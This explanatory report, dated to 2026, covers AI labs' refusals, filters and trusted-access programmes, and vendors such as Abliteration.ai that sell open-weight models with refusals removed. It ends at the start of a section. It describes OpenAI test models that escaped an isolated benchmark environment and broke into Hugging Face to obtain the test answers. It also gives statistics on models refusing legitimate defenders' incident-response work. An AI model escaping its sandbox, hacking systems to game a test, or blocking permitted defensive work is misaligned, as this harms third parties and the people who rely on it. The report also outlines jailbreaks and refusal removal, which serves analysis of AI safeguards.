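# Firms that serve customers the large AI labs turn away

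## Why AI labs turn customers away, and who serves them instead

The companies that train the largest AI models refuse some customers and restrict what the rest may do with the models. The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of forbidden uses. They also train their models to decline some requests, scan traffic for misuse and close accounts. These limits affect fraudsters, but also security engineers responding to an attack, soldiers, adults who want erotica, and companies with a Chinese parent. Customers in these other groups still want a model, and other firms sell them one.

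A company that trains large general-purpose models is usually called a lab. A vendor builds a product on a model and sells it. It may work closely with the lab or have no dealings with it. An integrator is a vendor that fits a model into one customer's systems, often a government's.

### How a lab turns a customer away

When a customer complains that "Claude refused" or "ChatGPT refused", the complaint may refer to any of several quite different events.

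A refusal in the strict sense comes from the model, and nobody at the lab has to read the request. During training, the lab rewards the model for declining requests that look harmful, which changes its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The model has little besides the text to judge by, and a hospital's security team may well paste in the same malicious code as the gang attacking the hospital.

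The lab runs safeguard filters around the model. These separate programs, often classifiers that sort text into harmless and suspicious, can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. In its *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, Anthropic tells customers to expect "real-time safeguards that may block or limit certain outputs", and adds that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

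OpenAI changed how it filters requests during 2026. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's account of OpenAI's coding tool, reports that in April OpenAI sent any request with suspicious signals to a model with weaker hacking skills. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI rerouted all its requests until the user cleared the flags or the restriction lapsed. By June OpenAI was running an extra automated check instead, and after a burst of flagged requests it could apply that check to everything the account sent, whether or not it concerned security or biology. According to OpenAI's later help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the user's answer then arrives late or never appears.

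A filter's block and a model's refusal look much alike to the customer, and both stop some permitted work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) loosens safeguards for vetted security workers, but the company warns in its guide to the program that approved users may still encounter "model refusals and classifier blocks" on allowed tasks.

The usage policy is a contract, so it binds the customer even if the model would comply. Claude might answer a string of ordinary engineering questions, but a customer who used the answers to build a targeting system would still be in breach, because Anthropic forbids customers to "produce, modify, design, or test weapons" and lists battlefield management among the forms of tracking it bans. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also prohibit weapons work, along with "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes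 without our review and approval", so an army would need OpenAI's approval first. The much shorter list in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention weapons or the military.

The labs also differ on sexual content. Google forbids "content created for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification", and Anthropic forbids explicit material, including erotic chat. OpenAI prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate images and anything sexual involving minors, but has no general ban on sexual material for adults. One lab's policy may therefore allow a vendor that another's excludes.

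All three companies also allow exceptions. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers, OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case, and Google allows them for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. These exceptions presumably help government ministries more than small startups.

A lab can also drop the customer altogether. OpenAI reserves the right to "withhold access where we reasonably believe it necessary". Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. That total covers accounts rather than firms and combines breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the regional rules, so it doesn't show how many businesses were turned away. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening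 an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban.

Established vendors can lose their supply too. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the startup behind the coding tool Cursor. That month OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it planned to stop supplying Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it was doing so because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that the agreement gave OpenAI a limited window to cancel after a change of control.

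Labs also turn customers away because of where they are or who owns them. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it supports, and anyone who uses its service elsewhere, or offers it to others there, may lose their account. Anthropic extended its regional rule to ownership in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It now excludes any company "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by firms with headquarters in an unsupported region such as China, wherever the company itself operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. These rules apply whatever the customer's purpose, so Anthropic would exclude even a recipe app in Singapore if a Chinese company owned most of it.

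Each of these obstacles creates an opening for a different kind of business. A company that wants Claude but is barred because of who owns it needs an intermediary willing to pass its requests along, and a model with its refusals trained away wouldn't help. An army that objects to a contract clause needs a lab with different terms, or a model whose supplier can't veto how it is used.

### From the lab to the end customer

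There are often two other companies between an AI lab and the person using its model. The lab trains the model, and a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google may host it and sell access through its own service. A vendor rents that access and builds a product with it. The end customer, who might be a bank, a military unit or a child with a talking toy, may never learn which model the product uses. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but it does not require them to name Claude.

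On paper, the lab's rules apply to everyone from the reseller to the end user. Anthropic applies its usage policy to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products that include Claude. Its *Commercial Terms* bind customers and their users to that policy and to the regional rules. Cloud companies' own terms and the licences on downloadable models add further rules.

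A lab may know little about the customers of the companies that build on its models. OpenAI used to review applications before developers could launch them. According to the change log in its usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. It now requires platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, but this doesn't apply to vendors that only use a model to power a feature of their own product.

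For an ordinary product, the lab depends heavily on what it can infer from traffic. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a typical arrangement, in which automated systems scan requests for violations and a manual process deals with projects that repeatedly look suspicious. Such scanning should work fairly well on a request for malware, but it provides much less evidence when the request is innocent and the problem is who is asking, as when a six-year-old asks for a story.

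### Renting a model and running one

Vendors get their models in one of two ways. The more common way among customers of the American labs is to rent access through an API, which sends each request from the vendor's software to a model running on someone else's computers and returns the answer. Each request includes a key that identifies the account. Because the lab or its cloud partner controls the computers, it can filter the traffic, replace the model or cancel the key, which stops the vendor's product from working.

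A lab's ability to cut off access acts as a kill switch for malicious software that queries its commercial model, according to *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a survey by Ciancaglini and Sancho for the security company Trend Micro. Labs can cut off legitimate companies in the same way. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, warned throughout July 2026 that closed models give their providers immense leverage, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). His example was Anthropic, which cut off the coding startup Windsurf while developing its own coding tool. Mistral stands to gain from such warnings, but the Cursor affair a month later made them somewhat more credible.

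The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters, or weights, the lab has published for anyone to download. The vendor downloads the model and runs it on machines of its choosing. Requests don't pass through the lab, so the lab can't inspect them or cut off the vendor's access, and its filters are absent unless the vendor installs some. The lab can decline to publish its next model or sue over a breach of the licence, but it has no technical means of recalling copies already made.

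A vendor that has a model's weights can also change the model. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so altering them can weaken it. The result is a reduced-refusal model, which declines far fewer requests than the original. This used to take time and deep expertise. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), it has become far easier in recent months.

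A vendor that uses an open-weight model doesn't depend on the lab for access to it, but many vendors rent their servers and must follow the server owner's terms. Customers can also still lose access, because a firm that hosts an altered model and sells it through an API can cut them off just as a lab could.

This matters because the leading downloadable models are often not too far behind the best closed ones, according to Sirisha Rambhatla, who led tests of them at the University of Waterloo and is quoted in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. In *The safety penalty*, Cisco Talos argues that defenders once put up with refusals because closed models reasoned so much better, but that open models have closed most of that gap while the newest closed models have tighter guardrails. It says each refusal delays a defender, so caution often favours the attacker. This is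 a plausible account of why demand has grown, although Cisco has an interest in the matter because it sells security products, and its argument leaves out the attackers whom the same guardrails stop. At least one seller targets that demand directly. The search keywords on the home page of Abliteration.ai, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, include "claude refused prompt alternative".

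### Other reasons to leave a lab, and other sellers

Many vendors adopt open-weight models even though no lab has refused them anything. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, saw its gross margin fall from about 50% to minus 50% in the first half of 2026 as its customers' use of rented models rose sharply. Constantin reports that Harvey released its own model in August, built on Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and that the margin turned positive again after that and other changes. Anthropic would have liked to keep the business, and told investors that Harvey still needs its Opus model for the hardest work.

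Privacy is a second motive, though a less clear-cut one. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days, and many companies reacted angrily, according to *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026). Some of them now look to open models on machines they control, though they have to run those machines themselves and might get weaker performance. Such a company is declining a condition of sale rather than being refused for who it is or what it wants to do. This distinction is harder to draw when a vendor's main selling point is that it keeps no record of what users ask, as with anonymous chat services.

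Some of the customers that AI labs turn away are criminals. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the annual cybercrime review from the police agency Europol, describes a dark-web trade in language models built or adapted to work without ethical constraints. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) found that the sellers imitate ordinary software companies, offering subscriptions, private support and delivery over the messaging service Telegram. Their products are often not what they claim. One service, Xanthorox, charged $300 a month for an uncensored model supposedly running on its own machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho examined it and concluded that it was probably passing requests through disguised channels to mainstream models such as Google's. At the end of 2025 they found no models that criminals had built themselves and ran on dedicated infrastructure. Most sellers were bypassing the safeguards of commercial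 models, so a provider could cut off their service by cancelling their access key. Rapid7 reports that in early 2026 sellers were also using altered open-weight models.

A legitimate vendor differs from these sellers in that it trades openly, under its own name, for purposes that are lawful where it sells. This is a better test than technique, since both may start from the same downloaded file. It is also better than relying on product labels, because CyberScoop notes that some underground tools are described as "penetration testing", the ordinary name for authorised attacks that probe a client's defences. Firms that sell military software or adult fiction pass the test. Resellers who route a lab's model into China are harder to classify, because Anthropic, for one, forbids customers to provide access in places it does not support.

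The firms that fit this description, or nearly fit it, do very different kinds of work. Hugging Face, the leading site for downloading open-weight models, is included as a customer because its staff ran into the safety blocks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during a breach in July 2026, according to the *Washington Examiner* article *The ‘dangerous’ AI models are the ones saving us*. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, sells a version of the Chinese lab Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. EdgeRunner AI and Smack Technologies build models for soldiers, and the contractor Palantir supplied the Pentagon with a product that included Anthropic's Claude.

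Toy makers sell children talking products that run on models whose labs bar children from using them. Resellers supply customers in China. Venice.ai and many companion apps offer sexual content, anonymous chat or both, and must follow the rules of payment companies as well as labs. In June 2026, the restriction came from the United States government, whose directive against use by foreign nationals led Anthropic to take two new models offline within days of unveiling them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

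## Hugging Face, July 2026: a breached company refused by the models it asked for help

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems without anyone directing them. An agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out its own steps. When the company's security staff asked commercial models to help investigate the break-in, safeguards blocked much of the work, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hugging Face has published two reports on the incident, and so has OpenAI, whose models turned out to be responsible. This makes it a fairly well documented case of a refusal sending a legitimate customer elsewhere.

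### The blocked investigation

Hugging Face detected the breach through a pattern in its security alerts, which it sorts with a language model, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The intruder had collected access credentials and spread through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Staff closed the flaws it had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials.

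They also had to establish what the intruder had done. According to the company's second report, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the recovered activity ran from 9 to 13 July and included about 17,600 separate actions. Reading that many log entries by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Staff had to submit large volumes of the intruder's actual commands, along with its exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and traces of the channels through which it controlled the machines.

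Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models through APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not at first say whose models these were, and Fortune (2026) reported only that one of the leading American companies had made the model. Hugging Face's second report said that staff had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", Fortune reported on 29 July. The safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The *Washington Examiner* included OpenAI's models among those that blocked the requests, but the Fortune and noze accounts of Hugging Face's report name only Anthropic's.

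Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai and the predecessor of the GLM-5.3 that Abliteration.ai sells in altered form. On Hugging Face's own machines, they ran a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. It helped them decipher most of the code that the intruder had disguised. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours. The company also saw an advantage in keeping the logs, and the live credentials they referred to, in-house.

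Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, though it says this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face's business is distributing open-weight models, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but the advice may still be right. Companies without spare hardware will find it harder to follow. One reader asked under the disclosure what a smaller firm should do, and another replied that four of Nvidia's desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of work.

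### The intruder was OpenAI's

On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, but suspected either a commercial model that someone had tricked past its safeguards or an open-weight model that had none. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach that same day, unaware that OpenAI itself was the cause, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). On 19 July OpenAI found suspicious activity on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had uncovered, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

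On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the breach. It had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's answers, and broke in to get them. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests, but they also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. OpenAI's later technical report attributed most of the activity to a research model that the company had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, also took part.

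OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in its public products to measure the models' full capabilities. The attack is therefore poor evidence of whether such filters stop attackers. It is better evidence of how they hinder defenders, although the filters that hindered Hugging Face belonged to a different lab. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that American models attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped it respond.

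### Why a filter cannot tell an investigator from an attacker

Suppose an analyst and a criminal each paste the same exploit code into Claude and ask how it works. The analyst wants to know what the code reached, and the criminal wants to know why it failed. A filter that judges only the text has to treat them alike. An explanation from the analyst wouldn't reliably distinguish them, because the criminal could type the same one.

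Anthropic accepts, in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, that the difference between legitimate and harmful use in much professional security work lies in who is asking and whether they have permission. The company sorts security requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It puts log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering in the benign group, and says that any blocks on these requests are probably mistakes. Most of what Hugging Face wanted was permitted by that standard.

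A permitted task can involve a lot of prohibited material. Anthropic also bars customers from writing or debugging malware and from setting up covert control channels, and the log of a break-in contains plenty of both. The filters on Opus 5, a more recent model, check everything the model reads, including files, so Anthropic warns that content the user never typed can set them off. The attacker wrote most of the text in an incident log. In October, three months after Hugging Face ran into the problem, Anthropic was still telling customers that its filters might interrupt malware analysis.

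Some of the trouble comes from cruder mistakes. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models turned away people who were certainly defenders, using 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which teams protect computer systems. The models wrongly refused 291 times, or 12.2%. The rate was 19.5% for a model whose developer emphasises safety, 10.2% for another leading model and 6.6% for an open-source one. The models refused 30.5% of requests that included words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of requests with the same meaning but no such words. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not remove the effect. This suggests that the models were reacting to vocabulary, which better training could correct. Better training would not help with the fifty lines of code, where the defender's text and the attacker's are the same.

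A filter typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the lab sets the score at which the filter blocks a request. Lowering that threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, because some legitimate requests look as dangerous as attacks.

Tightening a filter can stop far more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose 10,000 requests contain exploit code, and attackers sent 100 of them. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 10% of the others stops 90 attacks and 990 legitimate requests. If the lab tightens it to block 99% of the attackers' requests and 30% of the others, it stops nine more attacks and 1,980 more legitimate requests. That could still be worthwhile if one of those nine attacks would have shut down a power grid, which is among the worst cases that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) considers.

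*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) criticises labs for banning broad topics and for relying on what users say they intend. It proposes that labs look at the technical substance of a request and weigh how much the answer would contribute to an attack against how much it would help a defender, while also considering how often legitimate users need that kind of help. This approach would probably have favoured Hugging Face, since explaining an exploit that someone has already used helps the victim a great deal and the attacker very little. It would do less for a firm that tests its clients' defences, because the tester may need the same working exploit as a criminal.

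### Complaints about Fable 5, and Anthropic's answer

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners but released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with heavier safeguards than it had ever used. According to SC Media, the safeguards first check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, then use a classifier. Anthropic usually passed flagged requests to a weaker model, at first Opus 4.8.

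Many customers thought the filters went too far. it-daily's *False Positives* describes developers who were moved to Opus when they asked Fable 5 to look for unused lines in their code. Words such as "security", "vulnerable", "hook" and "unsafe" could trigger the switch, and "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the Rust programming language. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained the filters were "overly broad", though it mentioned this as a sign of how strong the safeguards were.

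Anthropic's fuller answer is that it blocks many harmless requests on purpose. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it describes a "safety margin" in which the filters stop some requests it knows are probably benign, and a request must look very clearly safe to get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One reason is that people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the filters. Many jailbreaks get the user only slightly past what the filters allow, so with a wide margin they yield only help with a task that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic also presents the margin as a tradeoff it accepts in order to offer Fable 5's other abilities to everyone.

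A government order forced Fable 5 offline in June. Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with an additional classifier, which it said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The activity that Hugging Face later reconstructed began eight days after the relaunch, so its staff probably encountered Fable's filters when they were close to their strictest.

Published measurements of the problem vary widely. Varin Khera, a co-founder of the security startup SECStrike.ai, told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had reported a false positive rate of roughly 5% and that the startup's own tests had found a significantly higher rate, but he gave no figure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from two independent testing firms. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI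 reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

These numbers can all be right. A filter aimed at biology and security may block almost everything in those two fields and little elsewhere, so the average refusal rate over all users could be low even if biologists and security engineers were refused almost every time. Both testing firms' counts may include questions Anthropic meant to block, so they aren't counts of false refusals. None of the figures covers incident response specifically, so they can't show how typical Hugging Face's experience was.

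Anthropic has changed some of its restrictions. It launched Fable 5 with one set that users could not see, separate from those for cybersecurity and biology. In June it apologised, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and made them visible. It has also reworked the biology filters. Anthropic says it is trying to make the safeguards for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, more precise, with "fewer false positives than there are today".

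### Trusted access

Both labs have also tried to get the information missing from the text. Under trusted access, a lab checks who the customer is and what the work is for, then relaxes the safeguards on that customer's account.

OpenAI started its version in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. An ordinary user who asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit might get a warning with a link to the program, or an offer of something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. OpenAI gave verified users more leeway for defensive work, listing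 malware analysis as an example. Hugging Face joined the program only after the attack, when its staff were already using GLM-5.2.

Anthropic began more cautiously. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of important companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so they could start securing the most important systems before models with similar abilities became widely available. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations by June. The Cyber Verification Program is for everyone else in security. It at first offered a single level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has had three tiers and has included Mythos, and Glasswing members are moving into the top tier. The program does not cover Fable, so a verified customer who wants relaxed safeguards has to use a different Claude model.

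OpenAI now calls its program Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red. The two labs' current terms are as follows.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the lab checks | What it unlocks | Target waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adults applying for themselves | Identity, the planned security work and the risks | Fewer refusals in incident response, malware analysis and similar work, on some models | None given |
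| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | The same, for more sensitive work | Advanced authorised testing, and the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber | None given |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, the security work, and account security | Incident response, malware analysis and the checking of reported flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also accreditation or proof of past testing, and staff background checks | Authorised attacks on a system to test it, and exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
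| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None |

Approved customers still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in all three tiers. OpenAI permits work only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test.

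Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower tiers both cover incident response and malware analysis, so Hugging Face would probably have got much further with a commercial model if it had enrolled beforehand under today's terms. Enrolling in the middle of an attack would be harder. Anthropic has cut its target turnaround for Defense Access from seven business days to two, but the activity that Hugging Face reconstructed lasted only about four and a half days. On many accounts, an administrator must also turn on access after approval. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red, so the Blue tier makes no difference on them.

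Trusted access also does little to help a company that wants to keep its evidence private. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. It makes exceptions only for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI says that Daybreak approval does not include a zero-data-retention agreement. A security team with live passwords in its logs might reasonably prefer to run its own model, even if no lab would refuse its requests.

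Some legitimate security workers can't get the access they need. Independent researchers can apply only for the lower tiers. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with offensive security certificates and can show evidence of recent client work. A new firm therefore has to win its first clients without that access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. It considers the laws where an applicant operates and whether anyone there could force the applicant to hand over access.

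Security vendors approved to protect their own systems still can't use that approval to serve clients. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and directs companies with customer-facing products to a separate partner program. Anthropic will consider managed services, in which the vendor's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work, and defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet take applications for products in which the customer writes the prompts, so a startup that wants to sell one with relaxed safeguards has to build it on someone else's model.

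## Abliteration.ai: a hosted model sold for not refusing

Abliteration.ai altered the weights of an open-weight model to suppress refusals, and it lets customers send requests to the model through an API without asking them to prove who they are. Anthropic and OpenAI want a security firm to prove its identity before they relax their safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't yet relax them for products whose customers write their own prompts.

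The startup began in 2025. On 31 August 2026 it launched abliterated-model-large-v2, its version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In the launch post, which Wright quotes, it promised the "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work other models refuse to do". Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August with a warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave early access only to selected security partners and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. If it kept to that schedule, the weights came out around Friday 28 August, and Abliteration.ai had its altered version on sale the following Monday.

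### Customers and prices

Abliteration.ai promotes its product by arguing that labs misjudge legitimate work. "Many teams do not want an unsafe chatbot," it writes in *AI refusal alternative for legitimate security, defense, and safety work*. It says these teams want a model that will finish internal jobs that the usual providers misclassify. The firm complains that those providers often judge a request by its topic and ignore whether the customer has permission. Linder, Segal and colleagues make a similar criticism of the labs.

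The firm lists four groups of customers and the refusals it expects each to have met. Security testers get blocked when they ask for exploits or malware analysis, and defence contractors when they write threat scenarios for training. AI safety teams can't get the hostile prompts they need to test a model's guardrails. Trust-and-safety teams, which police abuse on online platforms, need thousands of examples of harassment and scams to train detection software, and a lab's model may refuse to write them. Abliteration.ai considers generating this training data its most valuable use. It also markets to publishers and studios whose scripts involve violence or intimacy, in *AI for creative and publishing teams without overcautious filters*.

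These needs are real, though a firm's list of target customers is weak evidence of who uses its service. Switching from OpenAI or Anthropic takes very little effort because the service accepts requests in both labs' formats. A developer can keep the same program and change only the web address and the API key.

The service is also cheap. *Pricing* lists subscriptions in May 2026 at $20 a month for an individual and $50 for a team. Both plans work out at $3 per million tokens (the word fragments vendors use to measure text), so $20 buys about 6.7 million. *Abliterated Model Large*, from modelcompare.dev, shows a reseller called NanoGPT offering the firm's large model from 27 August, at $3 per million tokens sent and $5 per million received. Abliteration.ai presumably knows less about customers who buy through a reseller.

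### What the firm still blocks

Abliteration.ai has kept a few limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. They can't make images or video. The firm advertises that its model refused only 3 of 100 requests in a test of harmful behaviour.

Abliteration.ai also filters requests before they reach its model. In *LLM image moderation API*, dated May 2026, the firm explains that it sends each customer's text and images to OpenAI's free moderation service, which scores them for categories such as sexual content, violence, self-harm, harassment and "illicit" advice. If any score passes a threshold, the firm rejects the request. Customers can't switch this off on the ordinary service, but those who use the firm's separate rule-setting product can choose their own categories and loosen the thresholds.

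How much the filter stops depends on the firm's thresholds, which that document doesn't give. A strict setting for illicit advice would presumably block much of the exploit work that the firm advertises. OpenAI's classifier also appears to be weaker on illicit advice than on sexual content. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists scores of 0.747 for illicit text and 0.950 for sexual text, where 1 would be perfect. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the measure depends on how common each kind of text was in the test, but they give little reason to expect the classifier to reliably detect a criminal asking for hacking help.

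In May, Abliteration.ai had not finished its protections against child abuse images. It planned to compare uploaded images with databases of known abuse material, and described this as necessary before its public launch to businesses, though it was already selling subscriptions. It passed videos to the model after screening only the accompanying text. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected abuse images to the moderation service that Abliteration.ai uses, and offers approved organisations a separate classifier for them. Because the firm forwarded every uploaded image to the moderation service without checking it first, it couldn't be sure of following that instruction.

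The arrangement also seems to conflict with the firm's privacy promises. In *Zero Retention*, last updated in January 2026, the firm says it does not share customers' content "with third parties for any purpose". By May it was sending their prompts to OpenAI. It may have added the filter after January without updating the page, but a security team that chose the service to keep its clients' secrets away from the big labs would want to know that OpenAI was receiving its prompts.

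### Who can open an account

Abliteration.ai restricts its security service to authorised testing and research. Customers must have "explicit written authorization for any target systems", according to *LLMs for Security Teams*, and must obey the law and stay within the scope agreed with their clients. The firm says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts.

OpenAI's Daybreak has a similar rule, but OpenAI vets applicants first. Neither *LLMs for Security Teams* nor *Pricing* mentions an identity check or a requirement to show the written authorisation. A new user could try about 500 tokens without entering a payment card. After that, the main evidence of identity is whatever the customer gives to Stripe, which processes the firm's payments.

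A promise at sign-up may prompt an honest tester to check the paperwork, and it gives the firm a contractual ground for closing an account. It won't deter someone who already intends to commit a crime.

### Rules that the customer writes

The firm answers the charge of recklessness with Policy Gateway, a product it markets with the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." The customer writes rules, and the gateway applies them to each request. It can allow, refuse, rewrite or partly redact the request, or escalate it to a person.

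*Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* gives examples of how this is meant to work. A hospital's gateway removes a patient's details before the model receives the chart. A moderation team's gateway blocks the request "Help me harass my coworker." When a security researcher asks for a working demonstration of a known flaw "for our red team", the gateway allows the request because the customer has written a rule permitting authorised offensive work.

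A sample rulebook for a testing firm allows exploit writing and redacts any leaked passwords. It sends requests for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, to a human, along with requests outside the agreed scope. The firm can cap how much each employee uses, and each client gets a separate project with its own key. Because the key identifies the client, a well-written rule could catch an employee who uses it to ask about a different company. A lab's filter usually lacks information about the client and the agreed scope.

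That makes the gateway useful against a rogue employee, or against members of the public who use a chatbot the customer has built. It does very little to stop a customer who means harm. *The unrestricted LLM platform for high-risk industries* says policies are set by the customer's team, "not by provider defaults". A criminal could write rules that allow everything, or not buy the gateway. *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* answers the question of whether "uncensored" means "no rules" by saying that the customer's application "still owns legal, safety, and policy controls".

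The price also kept out some honest customers. In May, Gateway plans ran from $600 to $6,000 a month. They cost the same $3 per million tokens as the basic plans, so a heavy user paid nothing extra for the rules, but a small testing firm had to buy thirty times as many tokens as the $20 plan provided to get them.

### What a firm that keeps no prompts can see

Abliteration.ai doesn't store prompts or answers by default. It keeps the token count and time of each request, any error code and the billing details. The gateway also keeps an audit log of its decisions, which includes the project, the user, the rule that applied and the type of content detected, but no prompts. On the cheapest gateway plan, the firm keeps this log for 30 days, and customers can export it to their own storage.

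This arrangement makes sense for a company in Hugging Face's position, with live passwords in its files, but it also removes the evidence that other providers use to catch abuse. The firm partly acknowledges this in *zero data retention vs no training vs ephemeral processing*, which notes that a provider that promises not to train on customers' data may still store it "for abuse detection". Google Cloud, for instance, may log prompts to investigate suspected violations, and can suspend a customer who doesn't fix the problem. By default, it exempts customers on its master agreement from that logging.

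A firm can catch some misuse without keeping any text. A filter can check a request as it arrives, reject it and record only the rejection. If one account collects fifty rejections for sexual content involving minors in an afternoon, the firm doesn't need the prompts to know it should close the account. Abliteration.ai also lists rate limits and "anomaly detection" in its *Trust Center*, so it could notice a surge in traffic.

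Offensive security is much harder to police this way, because the same request can be legal or criminal depending on the target. Suppose a customer uses the model to break into a hospital on Monday, and the police contact Abliteration.ai on Friday. The firm could list the accounts that were active at the time and hand over their billing records, which it typically keeps for seven years, but it could not search customers' past requests for the hospital's name. If hundreds of customers were active that afternoon, all of them would be suspects, though most were doing ordinary work. The firm's promise to investigate abuse therefore depends heavily on what it notices while processing a request, or on a victim who already knows which account to complain about.

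### What GLM-5.3 can do

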